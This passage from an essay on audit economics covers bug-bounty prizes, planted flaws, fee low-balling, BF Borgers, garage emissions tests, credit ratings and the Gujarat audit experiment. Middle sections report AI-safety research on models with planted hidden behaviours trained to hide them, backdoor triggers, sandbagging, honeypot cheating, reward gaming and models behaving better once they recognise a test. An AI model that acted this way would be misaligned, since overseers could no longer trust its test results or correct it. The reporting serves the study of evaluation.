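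Inviting more people is a poor substitute for offering a larger prize. In one example in *Crowdsearch*, the chance of success rises from 48% with 10 invitees to 74% with 100, but only to 79% with 1,000, and no number of invitees could raise it above 80%. In another example, where very few people can search cheaply, going from two invitees to four even lowers the chance of success from 31% to 29%, because the extra competition discourages people from searching. Gersbach and colleagues show that adding invitees no longer lowers the chance of success if the flaw is hard enough to find.

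The limit on crowds also disappears if some people will search without pay, because a large enough crowd of them would almost certainly find the flaw. The curl project kept getting valid reports after it stopped paying for them, and AI scans, at a few dollars each, make searching nearly free. But the formula holds only if searches are independent, and people who use the same AI model may all miss the same flaw.

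The numbers in the worked example are invented, and a sponsor would have to guess most of them. Small errors can matter a lot. If the cheapest search cost $2,500 instead of $2,000, the $50,000 prize would attract nobody. The model also assumes that searchers know the odds, don't mind risk, and either search fully or stay away.

### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that sponsors hide a flaw on purpose and pay people to find it. Suppose the sponsor in the example moves $10,000 of its $50,000 budget to a planted flaw that each searcher has a 50% chance of finding. The size of the crowd now solves

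k = (40,000 × 0.5 / 2,000) × (1 − e^(−0.1k)) + (10,000 / 2,000) × (1 − e^(−0.5k)).

About 12 people search, and the detection rate for the real flaw rises from 37% to 70%. A $40,000 prize on its own would have attracted nobody. The planted flaw attracts searchers because they know that it exists and that they have a good chance of finding it.

Planting a flaw to encourage more searching raises the sponsor's expected payout from $9,300 to $23,900, because the sponsor nearly always pays for the planted flaw and pays for the real one more often. A single prize of about $68,600 for the real flaw would attract as many testers for the same expected payout. Planting is therefore more useful to a sponsor with a firm limit on how much it can promise than to one that can raise the prize.

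In the model, anyone who looks for the planted flaw also looks for the real one. Real testers might find the easy planted flaw, collect $10,000 and leave. A sponsor could discourage this by waiting until the end of the contest to reveal which flaw it planted.

Searchers also need to know that the sponsor has really planted the flaw it advertises. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the sponsor publish a cryptographic commitment before the contest. This is a string of characters that ties the sponsor to a particular piece of altered code without revealing it. When the sponsor publishes the code afterwards, anyone can check that it matches. A zero-knowledge proof could convince searchers from the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is, though in 2024 this was still difficult for practical software.

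### Planting flaws to measure testers

Planted flaws can also show how good a tester is. If a sponsor hides 20 flaws and the tester finds 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, although with only 20 flaws the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Most audit reports don't include a detection rate.

Gersbach and colleagues show that the easiest planted flaws attract the most searchers for the money. Such flaws are a poor measure of the searchers' ability, however. In the worked example, the crowd would find the planted flaw more than 99% of the time but the real one only 70% of the time. When someone reports the planted flaw, the sponsor learns that people took part, but not whether they would have found anything difficult.

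AI researchers plant flaws by training models to misbehave. For *AuditBench* (2026), Conmy, Bowman and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. They then compared different sets of tools by testing how well each helped an automated investigator uncover the behaviours.

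The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made models even harder to catch. The same investigator could therefore have a high or low detection rate depending on who prepared the test. Nobody designs real flaws to match these methods, so it is hard to know which rate would apply to them.

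*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise for models that deliberately underperform on tests to hide what they can do. The testers did not know which of ten models were sandbagging. The researchers warn that ten models and one testing team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Some methods looked promising after the game, but by then the people trying them knew which models were sandbagging.

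Suppose a tester finds 70% of planted flaws but only 20% of real ones. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a real flaw, and who relies on the 70% rate, will lower that estimate to 23% after a clean report. The correct figure is 44%. Planted flaws are more reliable for identifying bad testers than for estimating how many real flaws a tester will find, because a tester who misses most of the easy planted flaws is unlikely to do better on real ones.

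### More inputs than anyone can try

Testers have to sample the messages a user might send to an AI model because nobody can try them all, whereas a determined team can read every line of a smart contract.

If testers draw 100,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day could still have 300 failures daily. The figure applies only to ordinary use. Attackers choose their messages to cause failures and succeed far more often, as the Gray Swan competition showed.

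Some failures are almost impossible to find by sampling. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are ten quadrillion possibilities. A tester who can only send messages and read the replies would almost certainly miss it without some clue about the trigger.

Deeper access can supply such clues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites Casper et al. (2024) as showing that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks. With grey-box access, testers may be able to train the model further, for example to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then see whether it has the knowledge to answer them. With white-box access, they can examine the model's internal activity.

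Testers can also learn from material outside the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, calls this "outside-the-box" access. A tester who found the trigger phrase in the training data would not have to guess it. But in January 2026 outsiders often had only black-box access, and the developer decided whether they got more.

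### Models change after the test

Even a thorough test applies only to the version the testers had. Suppose a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw to 10%, and the developer then updates the model six times. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance that the current version has one rises to about 34%, but the original report would not reflect the increase.

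General lessons about models can go out of date just as fast. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude models in a honeypot, a test with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the instructions began with a line stating that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Four days before publishing the Fable 5.2 result, peralice had argued in another post that models often don't stop cheating when a test is obvious. The new result comes from a couple of days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative.

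### Models that recognise a test

If Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested, it might also do so when it works this out for itself, as models often can. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

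Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which conclusions still hold if a model behaves differently in tests. A flaw that testers find still shows that the model can misbehave in that way, but claims that a flaw is rare are weaker. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below an agreed limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, so the model passes despite exceeding the limit in real use.

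More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 5% but would not expose the problem. To find the gap, an auditor has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in conditions close to ordinary use.

Researchers disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that openly available reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and acting differently because of it.

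Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the right and wrong explanations moved its results in opposite directions. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would normally obey.

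Readers therefore need to know how recognition affected each particular test, because they can't mark down every clean result by a standard amount. Developers don't always report this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

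Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, according to a summary it co-wrote for the model's system card, published by Anthropic. Egregious misalignment means a gross conflict between the model's behaviour and what its developers intended. Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. The model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo wrote that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

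A less careful firm could have reported only that it "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment". The statement would have been true, but many readers would have concluded that the system had passed.

### How better testing can help

Testers can make a clean result more informative by stating in advance what they expect to detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4. The company took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. After the release, the company ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check its forecasts.

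Before checking the results, they recorded a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Behaviour at that rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 random conversations, though the grader still has to notice it. If testers report only that they found nothing, without a rate, nobody can later check the claim against what users experienced.

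Replaying real conversations also made the tests harder to recognise. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Most forecast rates were within two to five times the true ones. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model, but they did better where the rate changed substantially. The method is much less informative about determined attackers, because it samples what ordinary users do.

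Access to a model's internals gives testers another way to deal with a model that recognises tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during the test as it did with real users. Someone with only black-box access could not have done this. But the researchers had created the difference in behaviour themselves, so the result is open to the same doubt as other tests with planted flaws.

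Repeating tests helps most when the later ones differ from the first. Two tests that each detect half of all flaws will together detect 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. Real incidents are a good source of new tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after it caused problems, and built tests from those failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

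Incidents can also change the verdict on models that have already passed. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity tests, as its August 2026 risk report discusses. An audit contract could therefore state which incidents or updates require a new test, and when the old report expires.

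Outside auditors can do some of this forecasting without the developer's private records. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, the results were less accurate but still informative. An auditor with ordinary access to several companies' models could replay the same conversations on each, publish the expected failure rates, and repeat this after every update.

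## Why do auditors underbid, and does a low fee mean a poor audit?

A client can easily compare two auditors' prices, but it rarely knows how likely either one is to find a serious flaw. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to compete on price. Some bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as low-balling. *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?* (Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan, 2019) reports that by 1977 American legislators feared an underpaid auditor would skip necessary work, or go easy on the client to keep the account and recover the loss.

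### How an auditor can profit from a first-year loss

DeAngelo, who defined audit quality as the chance of finding and reporting a breach, also explained in 1981 why low-balling can make business sense. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the argument. An auditor's costs are higher in the first year because it has to learn how the client works, and changing auditors is costly for the client. The UK government's *Switching costs* mentions the risk that a new auditor will make more mistakes or disagree with its predecessor about how to treat an item in the accounts.

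An incumbent can therefore charge somewhat more than its yearly cost without losing the client. This extra yearly profit is called a quasi-rent. Bidders for a new client know the winner will earn it, so they compete it away in advance by cutting the first fee.

Suppose an audit costs 100 a year, the first one costs an extra 30, changing auditors costs the client 20, and the interest rate is 10%. Call the incumbent's yearly fee F. The client will leave if a rival's first fee is more than 20 below F, so F settles at 20 above the rival's first fee. A new auditor then loses 130 − (F − 20), or 150 − F, in the first year and earns F − 100 in each later year. At 10% interest, a yearly profit that continues forever is worth ten times its amount. Rivals undercut each other until the loss equals the value of the later profits:

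150 − F = 10 × (F − 100).

F is therefore about 104.5. The first fee is about 84.5 against a cost of 130, so the auditor loses about 45.5 and earns it back at about 4.5 a year. Changing the two extra costs gives different results:

| Extra first-year cost | Client's switching cost | First fee | First-year loss | Later fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 84.5 | 45.5 | 104.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 102.7 | 27.3 | 102.7 |
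| 0 | 20 | 81.8 | 18.2 | 101.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, the client pays the same fee every year, but the auditor still loses 27.3 in the first year. An auditor can bid below cost without discounting its usual fee, which makes low-balling hard to detect from fees alone.

Simunic and Stein thought the argument too mechanical. In 1986 nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and the argument took little account of clients wanting different kinds of audit. Barua and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Chan (1999) in which auditors compete on specialist skills as well as price. A specialist has fewer close rivals, so it may not have to give up its future profits to win the client.

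### What the auditor stands to lose

Suppose that in the fifth year the auditor finds a serious problem, and the client threatens to leave if the auditor reports it. The auditor can't recover its first-year loss whether or not it reports the problem. But if the client leaves, the auditor loses the later profit of 4.5 a year, worth about 45 in total. An auditor that had somehow charged the full 130 in the first year would lose the same amount.

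The threat to honest reporting therefore comes from the quasi-rent, which also causes low-balling. Barua and colleagues similarly criticize regulators for often arguing that auditors will be lenient to recoup their early losses. In practice, an audit partner whose bonus depends on the account's profitability may still care about those losses, but a rule against low first fees would leave the main temptation in place.

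DeAngelo also thought that quasi-rents could keep auditors honest. An auditor who covers up for one client may lose all the others if the truth comes out. If every client is equally profitable and discovery would drive them all away, an auditor with 100 clients gains by staying silent only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. For an auditor with three clients, the threshold is about 33%. DeAngelo concluded that bigger audit firms would be more independent.

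*Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether auditors go easy on the clients that matter most to them. Among companies that might have been in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger ones might not survive. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. But an auditor with a reputation to protect has a clearer reason to report the problems it knows about than to look for more. Simunic and Stein called the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a problem "very vague".

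### Do new auditors charge less?

For decades, the evidence seemed to show that auditors charge new clients less in the first year. Simon and Francis found such discounts in the United States in 1988, and *Audit Fees And Auditor Change* (Gregory and Collier, 1996) found price cuts followed by a recovery in British data for 1991. Discounting seemed to continue after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for American auditors after the Enron scandal. Barua and colleagues reviewed 34 American studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 of them reported significant discounts.

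They then argued that most of these studies had measured the fee wrongly. An American company's yearly audit fee includes reviews of its quarterly accounts. When a company changes auditors mid-year, the old firm has usually done some of those reviews, but the company has to disclose only what it paid the new one. Researchers were therefore comparing part of a year's fee with a full year's. Of the 27 studies known to have used only one auditor's fee, 23 found a discount, compared with two of the four that added both auditors' fees together where they could.

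Barua and colleagues tried several corrections on data from 2004 to 2015, which included 3,102 changes of auditor. Where companies had disclosed both auditors' fees, the total was about 6.5% higher than normal, probably because the new auditor had to repeat some of the old one's work. In the first full year after a change, fees were almost exactly normal. After adjusting for the date the new auditor started, the researchers estimated that a full first-year audit cost about 15% more than normal.

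That last figure depends heavily on the curve fitted to the starting dates. On the same curve, an auditor hired 30 days into the year would charge about 8% less than normal, even though it would arrive in time for every quarterly review. The result for the first full year is more robust, but DeAngelo's theory also predicts a normal fee by then, as in the worked example, where the discount is over by the second year.

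More importantly, these studies compare fees with other fees, whereas low-balling means charging less than the audit costs. If the first audit costs 30% more than usual and the fee is only 15% higher, the auditor can still lose money. Barua and colleagues give good reason to doubt that new auditors usually charge less than established ones, but their data don't show whether new auditors cover their costs.

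Clients can also get a discount without changing auditors. FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, from a research foundation for finance executives, says that organisations that invited competing bids reported fee cuts of 25% to 30%, even if they kept the same auditor. If the incumbent in the worked example cut its fee by 25%, it would charge about 78 for work that costs 100. If the reported cuts are typical, incumbents must either have been earning far more than the example allows or have found a cheaper way to do the audit. Organisations that suspected they were overpaying were probably the most likely to ask for bids, so the typical client might save less.

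### Do cheap audits miss more?

*Fee pressure and audit quality* (Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li, 2014) compared what companies paid for audits with a benchmark for a normal fee. In 2008, during the recession, companies that paid less than the benchmark had more errors in their audited accounts. According to Compliance Week, the study covered nearly 2,000 companies, almost half of which won fee cuts that year, and the concern was greatest for smaller audit firms. The recession makes the result hard to interpret, because a struggling company has reason both to demand a cheaper audit and to exaggerate its profits. Its accounts might have been worse even if the auditor had worked just as hard.

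Two studies of longer periods found a similar pattern. Christensen and co-authors examined fees from 2006 to 2010, and Compliance Week reports that audit firms stopped getting full compensation for risky clients, and that those clients then corrected their accounts more often. Beardsley and co-authors studied 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. Accounting Today's *Audit firms goof more after lowering fees and providing non-audit services* explains that offices under pressure to cut audit fees sold their clients more consulting and other services. Errors in clients' accounts rose most where offices did this. Pressure on fees may therefore harm audits by drawing an office's attention to more profitable work, even if the office never deliberately cuts corners.

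But a fee is a poor measure of effort. If a researcher's model predicts a fee of 100 and the client pays 80, the auditor may have skipped a fifth of the work, but it may instead have better software, or the client may keep unusually tidy books. High fees are just as ambiguous. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites a finding by Hribar and colleagues that companies that paid more than predicted had more restatements, apparently because auditors charged extra for accounts they expected to be troublesome. It also cites evidence from Doogar and colleagues that clients with unusually high fees tend to keep paying them after changing auditors. Both results would make sense if fees partly reflected how difficult the client was to audit.

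Elliott, Ghosh and Peltier, in *Pricing of Risky Initial Audit Engagements*, found the same thing in first-year fees. The four biggest audit firms, but not smaller ones, charged more to companies that had argued with their previous auditor or had other reported problems, such as doubts about managers' integrity.

Researchers try to separate effort from risk statistically, but the answer can depend on how they do it. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* discusses a study by Lobo and Zhao, in which higher fees went with fewer restatements once the model included whether the company had later corrected the previous year's accounts. Accounting errors often last several years, and if the same error affects both years, the researcher is using part of the result to predict itself.

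Barua and colleagues found no evidence that first-year discounts led to more restatements or fewer warnings from auditors. They counted any fee below their model's prediction as discounted, so their discounted group also included efficient auditors and easy clients. They cite one partial exception from China, where Huang and colleagues found that regulators were more likely to punish auditors over discounted first-year audits, but only if the individual partners who signed the accounts had also changed.

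A low bid can also come from ignorance. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models an incumbent who knows how difficult the client is and a rival who doesn't. Suppose half of all clients cost 100 to audit and the other half cost 140. A rival who can't tell them apart might offer 120. The incumbent can undercut that offer for the easy clients and let the difficult ones go, so the rival wins only clients that cost 140. An experienced rival would expect this and bid higher, but in the model difficult clients are still more likely to switch. Clients that switch pay less on average and are more likely to get a favourable report. Their new auditors are also the most likely to approve faulty accounts, even though nobody planned to do a bad job.

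### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, attracted small companies with low fees. It had 80 clients with publicly traded securities in 2019 and 173 by January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), an opinion piece by a former official of the US audit regulator. It was one of the ten largest audit firms in the country by number of such clients.

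The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, shut down the firm's public-company business that May. It found that at least 75% of the relevant filings by 369 clients had relied on audits and reviews that broke professional standards. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates, and the papers described planning meetings and reviews that never took place. The firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, paid $14 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

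In DeAngelo's model, an auditor who underbids does the first audit at a loss, expecting to earn the money back from later ones. BF Borgers could bid low without taking a loss, because copying an old audit file costs almost nothing. A client who sees a low bid can't tell whether the auditor is investing in a long relationship or planning to skip the work.

BF Borgers had many clients to lose, but that did not keep it honest either. The risk of losing clients deters bad work only if clients leave when they learn of it, and some did not want to leave. Donald Trump's media company said in 2024 that it would keep the firm as its auditor, although government inspectors had found faults in every BF Borgers audit they checked in two annual inspections (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024, *Trump Media’s accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate*).

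The firm's workload was a stronger warning than its low fees. Small companies are cheap to audit, and about 84% of its clients traded outside the big stock exchanges, which could explain the fees. But one person was responsible for 147 audits in a year. At 2,500 working hours, that is about 17 hours per audit, including travel, meetings and reading other people's work. Going Concern's *Withum Noped Out of Trump Media So Fast* quotes an inspection report that also identified one quality reviewer with 103 audits and another with 74. According to Securities Lawyer 101, the firm halved its number of qualified accountants while its client list grew.

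### Will cheap AI auditors drive out careful ones?

*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary linked to the established assessment firm A-LIGN, calls for rules on who may audit under the White House accord. It argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by others. A-LIGN would benefit if such rules excluded cheaper competitors. The worry about undercutting is still reasonable because the accord lets almost anyone bid, but without public prices, nobody outside the market can tell whether it has begun.

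Firms that sell several services can keep audit fees low for longer than DeAngelo's theory suggests, because they could sell audits at a loss every year if the audits brought in enough other business. A-LIGN's *AI Governance* page lists red-teaming and vulnerability assessments alongside audits and AI governance, though nothing on it suggests that A-LIGN sells audits at a loss. In 2000 the SEC raised this concern about accounting firms that used audits as "loss leaders" for consulting. Zellic made a similar bet when it cut Code4rena's contest fee to zero and relied on private audits for its profits.

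Some of the most respected AI evaluations are free to the developer. Donors cover the costs of METR, a non-profit evaluator, so we can't infer much about how hard it works from the fact that it charges nothing. A commercial firm that was just as careful couldn't match that price for long. METR has no fees to lose if it reports bad news, but it could lose the computing credits that some developers give it. If an evaluator can't replace such credits, they may give the developer as much influence as a fee would.

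Public money could reduce developers' influence over auditors. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's technology-policy agency, reported in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) that evaluators lacked money, computing power and data, and that people worried companies would capture the auditors they hired. It favoured more federal support for independent audits and red-teaming. A grant could replace a developer's computing credits, but auditors would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

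### Would minimum fees help?

If low fees lead to poor audits, an obvious remedy is to set a minimum fee. China's finance ministry issued rules in 2010 to stop first-year discounts, according to Barua and colleagues. The case for a minimum is strongest when an auditor wants to do careful work but can't win a contract at a price that covers its cost.

In the worked example, however, a minimum fee could make auditors less independent. Suppose the law requires a new auditor to charge at least the full first-year cost of 130. Changing auditors costs the client another 20, so the incumbent can now charge up to 150 a year for work that costs 100. Its quasi-rent rises from 4.5 to as much as 50 a year, which gives it much more to lose by reporting bad news. The client pays more, but the auditor doesn't have to do any extra work. At BF Borgers, which copied files, a higher fee would have increased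 profits without improving the audits.

Auditors who can't compete on price may also win clients in other ways, such as by offering faster reports or free advice, and some might do so by being easier to satisfy. A high minimum fee would also exclude small AI developers, a problem that Desai raises about expensive assurance in general.

A rule about the work itself would address the problem more directly, for example by requiring auditors to disclose how many hours they spent, who did the testing, and how many other audits those people were responsible for. The US audit regulator had proposed publishing similar measures for firms and individual audits, and Bloomberg Law's article criticizes it for being slow to introduce them. A clean report based on 17 hours of work would give a client or an insurer much better reason for suspicion than a low price does, although auditors can pad their hours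 and a longer test isn't necessarily a better one.

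## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A minimum fee stops auditors from competing on price, but clients can still choose the auditor who is easiest to satisfy. New York State, for example, fixes the price of a vehicle-emissions test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages there can't undercut each other, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars.

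### Garages with competitors nearby

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to go back to the same garage the next year. Losing a driver costs a garage much more than the test fee, because most garages also sell repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

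The share of cars that passed was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor turned about one failure in 100 into a pass. The estimate was slightly higher after adjusting for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and later ones added less.

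Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, and garages with many competitors nearby might have passed more cars for innocent reasons, such as learning better repair methods from each other. They therefore looked at garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of city governments and electricity companies. These garages have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby.

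A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars gave the researchers a second check. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer just before the test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Better repair methods would have helped both groups, but each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.25 percentage points in the older cars' pass rate and almost no change in the newer cars'.

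New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Competition had no detectable effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that garages were lenient because drivers could go elsewhere. An AI developer may privately want to hear about flaws, but when it needs a clean report to show others, it is in much the same position as a driver who needs a pass.

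### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and a bad grade makes borrowing more expensive. The borrower usually pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without paying. If only readers paid for AI audits, the audits would probably leak just as quickly.

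Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the American credit rating market. A third agency, Fitch, then grew through mergers, and its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference to study how the two older agencies responded.

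Where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the market's own view of bonds less closely. They also became worse at predicting which companies would fail to pay. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. (These two figures come from one version of the analysis.)

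Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a reason to protect its reputation, and a new rival reduces those profits. Borrowers shopping for a favourable rating can't explain much of the result, because the two older agencies rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the borrower paid.

The main objection is that something else about an industry may have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, finding, for example, that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profitability and that a company's accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) corrected differently for unobserved features of industries and found no link between Fitch's share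 and the level of ratings. If that finding is right, competition did not inflate ratings, although that alone would not explain why ratings got worse at predicting defaults.

Later evidence from ratings of governments is mixed as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Competition seems to have helped in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered, and other research that found competition had good effects on stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay them indirectly.

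That suggests looking at who pays, not only at how many competitors there are. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This fits the worry about the client-pays model better than the Fitch result does, but the agencies may also have differed in other ways.

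### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor.

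This system already had several safeguards that people might propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

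In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test new audit rules in an experiment covering 473 factories in and around Gujarat's two largest cities during 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
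|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiable; about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Independent repeat measurements of a random 20% |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

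Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made the repeat measurements, or back-checks. Their staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

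Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. In the back-checks, 59% of readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

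Under the new rules, that share fell by around 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them by lot than at the ones that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

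About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the gap came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the highest readings narrowed it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

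Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator seldom acted on smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit of an AI system may likewise have little effect on the developer if nobody acts on the findings.

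### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change did the most good, because random assignment, the central pool, the higher fixed fee and the back-checks all began together, and there were too few factories to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee and carried on as before. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. If auditors had been assigned but paid the old price, they would not have had enough money to do the work.

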